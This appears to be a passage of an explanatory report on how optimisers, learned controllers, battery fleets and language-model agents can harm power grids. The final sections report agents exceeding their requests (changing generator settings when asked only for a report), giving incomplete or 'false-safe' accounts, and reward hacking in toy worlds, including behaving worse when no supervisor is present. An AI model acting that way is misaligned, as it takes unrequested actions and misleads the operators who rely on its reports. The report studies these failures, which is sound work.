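*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In the paper's simplest case, where all options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 1,000 options it is about 3.24, so the prediction in the switching example would be 85.3%. A faster computer that searches more options with the same model therefore produces a more misleading forecast.

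If the model is right on average for each option, the chosen option's true line loading is, on average, at or above its prediction, even when the options are not equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a general proof, applied here to line loading. The optimiser picks the option with the lowest predicted loading, so the chosen option's prediction is no higher than that of the truly best option, which has the lowest true loading. The chosen option's true loading is also no lower than the best option's. The true loading minus the prediction is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. Because the model is right on average, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

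An engineer who tests the model on randomly selected options will find an average error of zero and correctly conclude that the model is unbiased. The bias appears only in the options the optimiser selects. Selection also undermines a pass mark. If the operator accepts only options with a predicted loading below 90%, an option with a true loading of 95% has about a 5% chance of passing. Among 100 such options, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, and the optimiser will find it.

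The effect is weaker when one option is far better than the rest, because the optimiser usually picks it for the right reason and there is little disappointment. It is also weaker when errors are common to all the options, because these do not change the ranking. If three-quarters of the variance in the switching example came from a shared cause, such as a wrong demand forecast, the expected gap would halve to about 3.8 points. The shared error could still push every option over the limit together.

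Results on line switching are mixed. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) warns that switching decisions that look promising in the simplified model may be infeasible in the full one. In one set of tests in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), the plan that was best in the simplified model had no feasible solution in the full model in any scenario. The selection effect predicts this result, but so would a simplified model that was wrong about most plans. By contrast, *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports an evaluation on 71 past operating days with data from the German transmission operators. Its plans also came from the simplified model, and all of them passed the operators' check with the full equations. So the simplified model can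 be good enough for switching, but its success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

A surrogate's worst-case error matters more than its average error, because the average is a poor guide to the error at the point the optimiser selects. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because training is also a search and can favour policies that exploit differences between the simulator and the real grid.

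### Small measurement errors and learned controllers

A wrong reading can change a learned policy's action even if nothing on the grid has changed. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, tested how large this effect can be. They trained policies to regulate voltage on simulated grids with 6 and 39 nodes, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. For comparison, they ran a conventional controller that plans ahead with the simplified DC model. They then altered only the readings, not the grid's underlying state. The errors were no larger than 5%, and were either random or chosen to distort the controller's actions as much as possible.

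The reward was a sum of penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, so a score closer to zero is better. These are the average scores on the 39-node grid over 200 test samples:

| Controller | Accurate readings | Random errors | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, DC model | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

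Worst-case errors made the learned policies' penalties more than five times as large, while the conventional controller's grew by about 70%. Random errors did much less harm on this grid. The PPO policy scored better with them, but its scores varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. On the 6-node grid, however, random errors alone lowered PPO's score from −0.13 to −3.11. In one 24-hour test, wrong readings led a policy to charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours.

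Worst-case errors affect a controller more than random errors of the same size, partly because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a controller adds up 100 readings with equal weights, and each may be wrong by one unit in either direction. Random errors would typically put the total off by about 10 units, but if all the errors are in the same direction, it is off by 100. Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, and some respond very sharply to particular combinations of readings.

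Chen and colleagues also tested a policy for line switching. Worst-case errors in its readings reduced its average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9, and random errors reduced it to 14.4. The policy performed poorly even with accurate readings, so these results are weak evidence about better policies. They found that the policy was sensitive to errors because it assigned almost equal values to its leading actions, so a small error was enough to change their order.

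A stronger switching policy coped better. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, ran a ready-made policy on a 14-node grid in Grid2Op and simulated missing or wrong readings that lasted half an hour on average. When each step had a 20% chance of a new fault in the readings, the policy still survived about 95% as long as it did with accurate readings, but it earned much less reward per action, which means it switched more for the same result. Deliberate errors of up to 10% at every step also left its survival above 90% of normal. Performance fell below 30% only when a second learned program chose the timing and type of error, including readings replaced by zero or by a very large number.

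These worst cases would require an attacker or extremely bad luck. The random results are a better guide to ordinary faults. They are milder than the worst cases, but not always mild, as the 6-node grid shows. A meter that reads consistently low falls somewhere between the random results and the worst cases, because its errors do not cancel over time.

### Conditions absent from the training data

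Even with accurate readings, a policy may have to control a grid unlike any it trained on. Pan and colleagues took the winning policy from the spring 2020 L2RPN contest and disconnected a randomly chosen line every 50 steps (about four hours of simulated time). The average time it kept the grid running fell from 738 steps to 55. A real grid would rarely lose lines that often, and some of the drop occurred because a grid that keeps losing lines is harder to control, even for a policy trained on such losses.

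Retraining helps to separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues continued the policy's training against a program that had learned which lines were most damaging to disconnect. In a test with random disconnections, the retrained policy survived 308 steps and the original 65, so unfamiliarity accounted for much of the failure. With no disconnections, the retrained policy survived all 864 steps, so the extra training did not harm its performance in normal conditions. Under attack, it still fell well short of that number.

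Ordinary test scores do not reveal this weakness. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) explain in *Closing the Loop* that good results on test data mean little if real conditions differ from those data. They also calculate that a model with only ten inputs, each divided into ten levels, would need ten billion simulations to cover every combination, so training cannot cover every condition.

Unfamiliar conditions can also make bad data more harmful. Hu and colleagues trained five policies on the true demand figures, then tested them with the raw forecast, the corrected forecast and the true figures. Under normal variation, every run lasted the full 3,000 steps whichever figures the policy saw. When swings in demand were 1.4 times as large, 45 of 50 runs lasted with the raw forecast, 48 with the corrected forecast and 49 with the true figures. The differences in survival are small, but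 using the raw forecast instead of the corrected one reduced the policies' reward by more than twice as much as it had under normal variation.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is a safety margin, and the selection effect determines how large it has to be. With a prediction error of 3 points, a margin of 4.9 points gives a 5% chance of accepting a single option that is really at its limit. If the optimiser can choose among 100 such options, the margin has to be about 9.8 points to keep the chance that any of them passes at 5%. In the earlier example of a town with a 100 MW line, where each megawatt bought locally instead of remotely costs €60 an hour, the wider margin would cost about €590 an hour instead of €300 whenever the line is the bottleneck.

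The operator can also correct the predictions before comparing them. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand, which pulls extreme predictions back towards the average. If the true loadings of the 100 options also varied with a standard deviation of 3 points around 95%, the best prediction would be about 84.4%. The corrected figure is 89.7%, which is what the operator would get on average. The correction doesn't reduce the capacity available, and it shows that optimising was still worthwhile, since 89.7% is better than the average of 95%. But Ben-Haim points out that the probability distributions it needs are difficult to know.

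Robust optimisation replaces a single forecast with a range and requires the chosen action to keep the grid within its limits across that range. If the town's demand could be 5 MW above forecast and the remote station would supply the difference, the plan must leave 5 MW free on the line, which costs €300 an hour. As long as the true values stay within the range, this guarantee holds however many options the optimiser searches. But it covers only the uncertainties someone has listed. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimal Transmission Switching for Renewable Integration* (2021) applies a version of the method to line switching but keeps the simplified power-flow model, so its solutions still need a separate voltage check.

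Such a check, using the full equations, addresses the selection effect directly if its errors are independent of the first model's, but it takes computing time. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) requires a full N-1 analysis of every switching plan before operators see it. There isn't enough time to analyse every candidate, so the program first discards near-duplicates and clearly inferior plans. For dispatch without switching, operators may soon be able to skip the simplified model. Johnson and Shin cite a full optimal power flow for 78,484 nodes that takes about 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 390 seconds on a conventional processor. Neither method corrects a wrong line record if both models use the same database.

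Frequent re-measurement can catch that kind of error. In the switching example, a reading taken after the action would show 95% instead of the predicted 87.5%, and the operator could reverse the switching if there was still time. Averaging four independent readings also halves the random part of a measurement error. These measures require more meters, communications and computing. Averaging also adds delay and does not correct a meter's constant bias.

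Controllers that learn as they operate can also be too cautious, which slows their learning. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical paper that is not specific to grids, shows that a policy can satisfy a limit in the estimated model and break it in reality. Its method adds a margin that is largest for actions the learner has seldom tried and shrinks as data accumulate. The method also needs a known safe policy to start from. In the paper's tests, an earlier method with more pessimistic margins kept returning to its starting policy for long periods and learned very slowly.

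## What happens when many optimisers respond to the same price?

An optimiser with a sound objective, accurate readings and an otherwise good model can still do harm if the model leaves out other optimisers. In several European countries, the software that runs batteries, electric-car fleets and small generators monitors the same published price. Each unit is too small to move that price much, so its software treats the price as fixed. Together, the units can respond with more power than the grid lacked.

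### Imbalance settlement and implicit balancing

Companies that sell, generate or buy electricity in European markets submit a schedule for each quarter-hour. Actual production and consumption never match the schedules exactly, so the transmission operator makes up the difference with reserves, which are generators, batteries and customers that change their output on request. Afterwards it settles accounts with each company:

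payment to the company = imbalance price × (energy delivered − energy scheduled)

The imbalance price depends mainly on the cost of reserves. It is high when the system is short of power, and low or often negative when the system is long, meaning it has a surplus. If the price is €200 per MWh, a supplier whose customers use 4 MW more than scheduled for a quarter-hour is 1 MWh short and pays €200. A battery owner who had scheduled nothing and discharges 4 MW over the same period receives €200.

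The second payment gives companies a reason to deliberately depart from their schedules. This is called implicit balancing (also passive or smart balancing), and some operators encourage it. Every minute, the Dutch transmission operator TenneT publishes the reserves it has requested and their highest and lowest prices, according to its *Balance delta* page. Germany does not formally allow implicit balancing, but *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) found strong indications that German companies do it anyway. Tolstrup and colleagues consider a ban difficult to enforce.

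Belgium has the longest favourable record. In 2012 its operator, Elia, began to apply the same price to surpluses and shortages. About 500 MW of small generators, mostly in greenhouses, started to respond to the price and provided up to 200 MW of support in real time. Belgium has added about 14 GW of renewable capacity since 2009, more than its peak demand of roughly 10 GW, yet Tolstrup and colleagues report that its imbalances are back at their 2009 level. Implicit balancing may not be the only cause, since Germany halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, and researchers attribute that reduction largely to better forecasts, cooperation between its operators and trading until minutes before delivery.

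### From a price to an overshoot

Optimisers overcorrect when their combined response is larger than the imbalance. For example, a system is 100 MW short and has 300 MW of batteries, which discharge at full power when the price is high and charge at full power when it is low. The operator publishes a high price, which reaches the batteries a minute or two later. They all discharge, leaving the system 200 MW long. The price falls, they all charge, and the system is 400 MW short. The price then rises again and the cycle repeats.

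If the two states last equally long, the average imbalance is (200 − 400) ÷ 2 = −100 MW. The quarter-hour accounts therefore record a 100 MW shortage, the same as if the batteries had stayed idle. Each battery has charged as much as it discharged, so its net energy is about zero, and the operator neither pays nor bills its owner for the repeated 600 MW swings.

A smaller fleet can start the same cycle. With 150 MW of batteries, the first response turns a 100 MW shortage into a 50 MW surplus. That is a smaller imbalance, but if the price flips, the batteries charge and leave the system 250 MW short. Even a fleet of exactly 100 MW can cause a swing, because once it restores balance, the price returns to normal, the batteries stop, and the shortage comes back.

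The example leaves out the operator's own reserves, which can make the swing smaller or larger depending on their timing. If reserves have already covered the 100 MW shortage when the batteries respond, the system has a 300 MW surplus until those reserves reduce their output. Reserves used to correct the swing are also unavailable for other faults. An operator with 500 MW of upward reserve has only 100 MW left while it covers a 400 MW shortage, and may then be unable to replace the output of a power station that trips.

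Real prices can change less abruptly than in the example. The Belgian price depends on the average imbalance so far in the quarter-hour, so a swing can easily flip it in minute 2 but usually not in minute 13. This rewards waiting until the price is nearly certain. To average 20 MW over the quarter-hour, a battery that waits until the last three minutes has to run at 100 MW. Tolstrup and colleagues warn that many batteries doing this at once can cause large deviations within the quarter-hour.

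Such swings have occurred on a real grid. In November 2024 TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 GW in the reserves it was requesting, and attributed them to companies' very large and fast response to its published data. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) quotes TenneT's warning of a risk to "the system stability of the entire continent". The companies' control methods are unknown, so the episode is evidence of the feedback loop but does not show what kind of optimiser drove it.

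### How much response is too much?

Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated the loop for Belgium minute by minute, using 2023 data. In each simulated minute, the operator covers the imbalance with the cheapest combination of reserve bids that companies had actually submitted. It then calculates a price from the reserves used so far in the quarter-hour and publishes it after a delay, which is two minutes in Belgium. The simulated batteries respond to the price, which changes the imbalance in the next minute.

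The batteries discharge at full power when the price is above one threshold, charge at full power when it is below a lower one, and otherwise stay idle, within limits on stored energy and daily use. Each can run at full power for two hours. The researchers set the two thresholds using data from 2022 and gave 20% of the capacity to owners indifferent to risk, 60% to owners moderately averse to it and 20% to cautious owners. The rule does not account for a battery's own effect on the price, because the study examined what happens when owners simply follow the operator's signal.

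The simulation compared three formulas for the imbalance price:

- The current formula sets a neutral price while the average imbalance is within 25 MW of zero. Outside that band, it takes the more extreme of two prices, one for fast automatic reserves and one for slower manual reserves.
- The second formula replaces the jump at 25 MW with a smooth transition.
- The third formula averages the two reserve prices according to how much of each the operator used. If it used 40 MW of automatic reserves at €100 and 1 MW of manual reserves at €1,000, the price would be about €122 instead of €1,000.

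With 200 MW of added battery response, extreme imbalances were rarer and the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Beyond that point costs rose again because the operator had to buy reserves to correct the overshoots, and from 450 MW they were higher than with no added response. All three formulas produced this pattern. The first two gave lower costs at low capacities, and the averaging formula gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards, probably because its milder prices triggered fewer batteries.

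Battery owners still made a profit at 450 MW and above. Profit per megawatt fell steeply over the first 200 MW and more slowly after that, but it was still positive when the batteries began to cost the operator money. Owners would therefore have a reason to keep adding batteries after the grid stopped benefiting. Cautious owners earned more per megawatt than moderate ones once the fleet reached 100 MW, possibly because they acted only at extreme prices, when an overshoot was less likely.

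The simulation also reproduced the hidden swing. As more batteries responded, the imbalances measured each minute changed clearly while the quarter-hour averages stayed almost the same, so an operator that monitored only the settlement data would have missed the problem.

The figures of 200 and 450 MW describe capacity added to whatever was already responding in Belgium in 2023, so they are not general limits. The simulation also left out reserve sharing with neighbouring countries, which could absorb part of a swing. An earlier simulation of Belgium in *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues, 2024) found that average imbalances began to grow above roughly 250 MW of response. The two results agree well, but they are not fully independent because the teams share members and both used data from 2023.

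### Would companies learn to stop overreacting?

A company that loses money in an overshoot might hold back next time. Lips and Lens tested this with a game between two companies. A power station fails and leaves the system 200 MW short, and each company has 150 MW available. If only one responds, the shortage falls to 50 MW and that company gains g. If both respond, the system is 100 MW long and each loses l. A company that does nothing neither gains nor loses. Neither company knows what the other will do.

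The best outcome for the grid is that exactly one company responds. This is also stable, since neither company could then do better by changing its choice alone. But the companies have no way to agree on which of them it should be. If each responds with probability p, the expected gain from responding is

(1 − p) × g − p × l

This is zero when p = g ÷ (g + l). At that value neither company can improve its result by responding more or less often, and the chance that both respond is p².

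Lips and Lens calculated g and l with a dynamic model of the German grid. They varied how late in the quarter-hour the companies decided, how fast their equipment was, and whether the price followed German rules (an average over the quarter-hour) or Dutch rules (the most extreme price in it). With German prices, fast equipment and a decision after one minute, p was 0.38, so both companies responded about 14% of the time. With slow equipment and a decision after ten minutes, p was 0.71 and both responded half the time. A late overreaction is probably cheaper because the shortage in the earlier minutes has already largely determined the price.

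The speed of the equipment mattered less. Equipment that took five minutes to reach full power, rather than 15 seconds, generally made an overreaction slightly more likely, but it made the resulting swing more gradual, which is better for the grid.

The researchers then let the companies learn from repeated play. Each company kept one score for responding and another for holding back, updated both from past results, and tended to choose the option with the higher score. Across many learning settings, overreactions settled at an average of 14% to 26% of games, depending on timing, equipment and price rule. In some settings, they occurred in more than half of games. The companies had no reason to change, because their gains from responding alone outweighed their occasional losses.

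Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in implicit balancing and that better implementation can reduce but not eliminate it. However, their results depend heavily on the assumption that companies sometimes choose the option with the lower score. When companies always chose the higher-scoring option, one company usually ended up responding alone, and overreactions fell to 0.5% of games or fewer. But the two companies in the model faced the same failure thousands of times, which gave them an unusually good chance to settle into this pattern. Dozens of companies facing a different imbalance each time would find it much harder. The model also has no second move, so it does not show whether an overreaction would grow into a repeating swing.

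### Profiting from a worse imbalance

The batteries in a herd worsen the imbalance as a side effect. An optimiser that can predict how its own output moves the price may profit from worsening the imbalance, another case of an objective that diverges from safety. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, searched for such opportunities using a simulated 10 MW battery and data from 2023. They fixed the battery's total energy for each quarter-hour and let the optimiser choose only how to spread it over the 15 minutes.

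A battery owner can profit from briefly worsening an imbalance because reserves respond within seconds or minutes, but companies pay for their average imbalance over a quarter-hour. In one Belgian example, the system had an average surplus of 2.66 MW and the battery charged at an average of 2.6 MW, which helped absorb the surplus. But in minute 7, when the operator was already using the most reserve, the battery briefly discharged at full power and added to the surplus. The operator had to call on more extreme bids, and the price for the whole quarter-hour fell from about −€85 to −€351 per MWh. At a negative price the owner is paid to charge, so the fall increased the payment for all the energy the battery had taken in.

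The paper reports a gain of €692.90, but that appears to be four times too high. An average of 2.6 MW for a quarter-hour is 0.65 MWh, which at a price difference of €266.51 per MWh gives about €173. The other gains in the paper are consistent with its prices. In a second Belgian case, steady charging would have lost €304.60, but a short discharge in the first minute turned that into a profit of €195.30. In a Dutch case, the battery gained about €550 by avoiding the minutes that would have triggered a less favourable price rule and pushing the price down in another minute.

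Karimi Madahi and colleagues describe the cost to the system but do not give a total. The battery adds to the imbalance in the minutes when the operator most needs help, so the operator has to activate extra reserves at extreme prices. Other companies pay too, because the same price applies to everyone. In the first example, they had a combined surplus of 2.66 MW, or 0.665 MWh, so the lower price added about €177 to their net bill.

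These results show what is possible under ideal conditions, because the optimiser knew every future imbalance and bid. A real battery would have to forecast them and would sometimes discharge in the wrong minute. The researchers also chose quarter-hours that illustrated the strategies, so the gains do not indicate what a battery could earn in a year. But the optimiser found how to manipulate the price by maximising profit, without being told to, and a learned policy with minute-by-minute control and good forecasts could do the same.

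A company can also profit without helping the power system when it has no influence on the price. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) describes two earlier studies with opposite results. In simulations of the Austrian market, traders' profitable positions helped the system, provided the operator published information promptly. A trading algorithm tested on German data from 2017 to 2019 would have made money without helping the system, because the imbalance price gave the wrong incentive.

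### Changing the price

Smoothing the price is the mildest remedy, and it made little difference in the Belgian simulation. The second formula gives the neutral price a weight of e to the power −(imbalance ÷ 25)⁴, which is about 97% at an imbalance of 10 MW, 37% at 25 MW and practically zero at 40 MW. This removes the price jump for small imbalances, but an overshoot of 200 MW is far outside the smoothed range. Averaging the reserve prices had more effect, but it also weakened the incentive to help when help was useful.

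Dual pricing removes the reward for departing from the schedule. A company with a shortage pays the high price for extra power, and one with a surplus receives only the low price, so any departure tends to lose money. TenneT has used dual pricing since 2001 for quarter-hours in which it activates reserves in both directions, unless the net amount of reserve moves steadily one way. TenneT's *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing* (2021), an application to the Dutch regulator to keep the rule, argues that a single price can't discourage surpluses and shortages at the same time.

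A company cannot know in advance whether dual pricing will apply. In the first few minutes, reserves may be moving in only one direction, and the price rewards companies that help. If the system later overshoots, the same companies may have to pay, a drawback that TenneT acknowledges. The rule was in force in 2024 and did not prevent the 1 GW oscillations. Tolstrup and colleagues report that under the dual pricing used in Belgium before 2012, companies that had been helping in extreme events often went back to their own schedules and made the imbalance worse.

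A price can also depend on location, which matters because a response that restores the national balance can overload a local line. In *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) simulated fleets of electric cars on a real distribution network in the northern Netherlands. When the country had a surplus and the price was strongly negative, the fleets all charged at once, often around 1 or 2 a.m., and overloaded the connection to the wider grid. The overloads totalled 86 hours over a year of prices from 2023 and 2024.

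Their remedy keeps the single price in most places. The local network operator forecasts congestion two quarter-hours ahead, and companies in the affected area lose the reward for departing from their schedules. On three summer days this removed every overload and reduced the fleets' profit by 8%, compared with 16% if the rule applied everywhere. But over the full year, overloads fell only from 86 hours to 73 with dual pricing, and to about 76 with a variant that pays helpful companies the ordinary day-ahead price. Profits fell by less than 2%.

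The operator could also anticipate the response before it publishes a price. Pavirani and colleagues combined a neural network that forecasts the imbalance with simulated batteries that react to each possible announcement. A search program then chose the announcement most likely to match the final price. With a perfect model and 250 MW of batteries, this reduced the average price error by about 20%. Under more realistic conditions, the reduction was 12.8%. The average imbalance fell only from 120 to 119 MW in the 250 MW test, so better announcements would reduce companies' financial risk but do little about overshoots. Elia also plans to publish price forecasts to avoid oscillations.

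### Changing the response

How far the batteries overshoot depends on how quickly they add power and how long they wait for news of the result. If the batteries in the 300 MW example add r MW each minute and the price reaches them τ minutes late, they pass the balance point and keep going until the news arrives:

peak surplus = r × τ, up to a maximum of 200 MW

In response to the 2024 oscillations, TenneT temporarily lengthened its publication delay from two minutes to five and limited how fast equipment could change its output to 20% of capacity per minute. It also increased its reserves and redesigned its automatic controller. Random delays can also slow the response. Great Britain's 2021 regulations on smart charge points require private chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal. The table applies these rules to the 300 MW example,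 assuming that units still waiting to start cancel if the price changes.

| How the batteries respond | Peak surplus, price 2 minutes late | Peak surplus, price 5 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Adding 20% of capacity per minute | 120 MW | 200 MW |
| Starting at random within 10 minutes | 60 MW | 150 MW |

The ramp limit reduces the surplus from 200 to 120 MW, and the longer delay cancels that benefit, although the swing is still slower than before. TenneT wanted the delay to make the outcome of a response less certain, so that fewer companies would respond. Lips and Lens consider the delay counterproductive, because it pushes decisions later into the quarter-hour, when overreactions are more likely. Nguyen and colleagues report that dual pricing then applied much more often and that companies came to see implicit balancing as riskier. The delay may therefore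 have discouraged some companies while worsening the timing of the rest.

Random delays work best when the response is not urgent, as with charging a car overnight, because they also slow down responses that the grid needs. If the system were 300 MW short, the batteries would need the full ten minutes to cover the shortfall. Random delays also do not protect a line from sustained overload. If every car in a district starts charging within ten minutes of a cheap tariff beginning at midnight, the load rises more gently but reaches the same level by 00:10.

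Bruninx and colleagues suggest that batteries should allow for their own effect on the price and for the reactions of others, though they did not test this. A simple calculation shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the reward per megawatt is proportional to the remaining shortage, so that an owner who supplies q MW, when all owners together supply Q MW, earns an amount proportional to

q × (100 − Q)

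A single owner of all 300 MW of batteries would earn the most by supplying 50 MW, and would never overshoot. Suppose instead that ten owners have 30 MW each. If each allows for its own effect on the price but assumes the others will stay idle, each supplies its full 30 MW and the system again has a 200 MW surplus. If each correctly anticipates the others, they supply about 9 MW each, or 91 MW in total, which almost removes the shortage. Lips and Lens therefore recommend a channel through which companies could coordinate.

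A controller that predicts its effect on the price well enough to avoid an overshoot can also find the kind of gaming that Karimi Madahi and colleagues describe. They suggest shortening the settlement period, for example to five minutes, or considering how many minutes a company spends helping. Settlement by the minute would remove the incentive in their first example. The battery would pay about €59 for discharging for one minute at −€351 per MWh, and the low price would no longer apply to the energy it took in during the other fourteen. Settlement by the minute would also penalise the batteries in the 300 MW example, because they would sell during a surplus and buy during a shortage they had made worse.

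## What changes when the optimiser is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent works from a goal in ordinary words, such as "clear the overload on the line to the town", rather than from a formula like the optimisers described so far. It chooses which calculations to run and which actions to propose. It can fail in the ways already described, for instance when nobody mentions the N-1 rule. It can also misread the goal, take an action that no engineer thought to forbid, or give a wrong account of what it did.

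### From a sentence to a proposed action

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that gives it a list of tools, such as "run a power flow" or "open a line". The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a request, or when the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

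*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its prototype, GridDebugAgent. A user asked the agent to disconnect a line in a simulated network and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent saved a copy of the network, opened the line, ran a power flow and found two nodes at 107% and 109% of nominal voltage, above the limit of 105%. It then lowered the voltage settings of two generators, ran the power flow again, found no violations and reported that it had repaired the network.

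The user had asked only for a report. The developers built the agent to make repairs, so the extra step was not a malfunction, and in a simulation it did no harm. On a live grid, the same step would have changed the settings of two generators without the agent being asked to do so.

The agent's explanation was probably wrong too. It attributed the high voltages to the disconnected line, but the same two nodes have the same voltages in another example in the paper, a 14-node grid with no line disconnected. The voltages in the agent's report came from the power-flow program, but the language model generated the explanation.

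### What the prototypes did

Several other teams have built such agents. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that answers questions about a grid by calling conventional solvers. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) went further and let a language model plan corrective actions, which other components tested on a copy of the network and reversed if they made matters worse. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a separate project, automated studies of whether a new power station or large customer can connect to the grid. All these systems ran on simulated grids.

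| Prototype | What the agent could do | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Run optimal power flows and outage studies, change a load | Optimal power flow on a 118-node grid, six language models | Every model succeeded |
| Grid-Agent | Switch lines, place and run batteries, reduce customers' load | Grids of up to 69 nodes with as many as 29 violations, six models | Four models cleared every scenario, two small ones 63% and 44% |
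| GridDebugAgent | Adjust generators and voltages, switch lines, reduce customers' load | 39 scenarios on grids of 14, 30 and 57 nodes | Cleared 8, 6 and 3 of 13 on the three grids |
| Grid-Mind | Run connection studies with eleven tools | 50 requests on a 118-node grid | Chose the right tool for 84% |

GridMind's perfect score mainly shows that the models called the solver correctly, since the solver did the arithmetic. In a second test, Jin and colleagues gave the models more discretion by asking each to name the five most critical lines without a fixed formula for "critical". Five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth listed one different line and reported 165%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the models were built and trained. They had no reference answer, so it is unclear whether the sixth model was wrong or the other five missed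 a worse outage.

One of GridMind's published logs also shows demand of 4,242 MW and generation of only 3,868 MW. The agent flagged the gap in its answer but still rated the solution's convergence as good. A bookkeeping error probably caused the gap, since the paper lists 54 generators for this grid and the log lists 53.

Grid-Agent counted a scenario as solved when no line was overloaded, no voltage was out of range and no node was cut off. It did not check whether the grid could withstand another component failing, so a solved scenario was not necessarily safe. The agent could also place batteries wherever they helped, which a control room cannot do during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues call the results superior to traditional approaches, but they compared language models only with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

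GridDebugAgent scored lower partly because it used GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best. It often ran out of rounds on larger networks. With a single attempt and no solver, GPT-4o cleared only 3 of the 39 scenarios.

The prototype closest to a control room is eGridGPT, which Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from the same laboratory, describes it as an assistant that interprets large numbers of alarms, tests options on a digital twin (a simulation matched to the real grid) and makes recommendations to operators. It prompts for a yes or no before each step. In one illustration, the same prompt appears for rerunning a power flow, which only uses computing time, and for changing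 the output of power stations. The slides give no accuracy figures.

### How good are newer models?

On small, well-defined problems, the best agents now make few errors. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) sets 41 engineering tasks and uses a program to recompute each answer. The two strongest agents met every hard constraint on 40 of the 41 published tasks and on all 41 tasks in a newly generated set. Four cheaper or open models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending on the model and the software that ran it. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small.

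Open-ended searches are harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the 20 most damaging double outages on a 39-node grid. An agent could check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines and transformers. GPT-5.5, the best of four language models, found 30% of the worst 20 on average. A simple rule, which checked the most heavily loaded pairs first, found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The agents could also have proposed changes to generation to reduce the damage, but none did.

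GPT-5.5 ran a calculation for every outage it reported. The information in its reports was accurate, but they left out an average of 14 of the 20 worst cases, and a reader would have had to repeat the search to find this out. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that an unsafe case is secure.

### How an agent differs from a fixed controller

In the earlier example of a town with two sources of power, the solver could choose only the output of each station. Suppose an operator instead asks an agent to clear the overload alarm. The agent could raise the local station's output or disconnect some customers. If its tools allowed, it could also raise the line's rating in the database. Each action would clear the alarm, but changing the rating would leave the line as hot as before.

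Most of the prototypes restrict the tools, which removes the third option, but even a short list of tools allows many combinations. If Grid-Mind uses one of its eleven tools in each of five rounds, there are 161,051 possible sequences, before counting the inputs that the model fills in. Engineers can test each tool but not every sequence. Shamseldein's program also reduces the scope for misreading by asking for any required information missing from a request instead of letting the model guess.

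A fixed controller leaves a record of measurements and commands. An agent adds a written summary, which an operator under pressure may read instead of the record. Trashchenkov excludes the agents' explanations from the score because a fluent explanation can accompany a physically impossible answer.

### An experiment in toy worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested what agents do when the reward they receive differs from what the designer wants. The tests used small text maps, not power grids, and the agent moved one square at a time. Each map had a visible reward and a safety score hidden from the agent.

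In one world, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the safety score always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward and 13 on the safety score. In another world, a boat is supposed to complete a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrows along it. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing the circuit.

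The prompts did not explain the goal, so confusion could explain some of this. To check, Çağatan and Zhao told a different model, which had also failed the boat task, to complete laps. Its safety score rose from −9 to 22, but another model had scored 48 without that instruction. Unclear instructions therefore explained much of the model's failure, though probably not all of it.

The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward alone. These are the approximate scores of the largest model:

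| World | Visible reward, before → after | Safety score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat race | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

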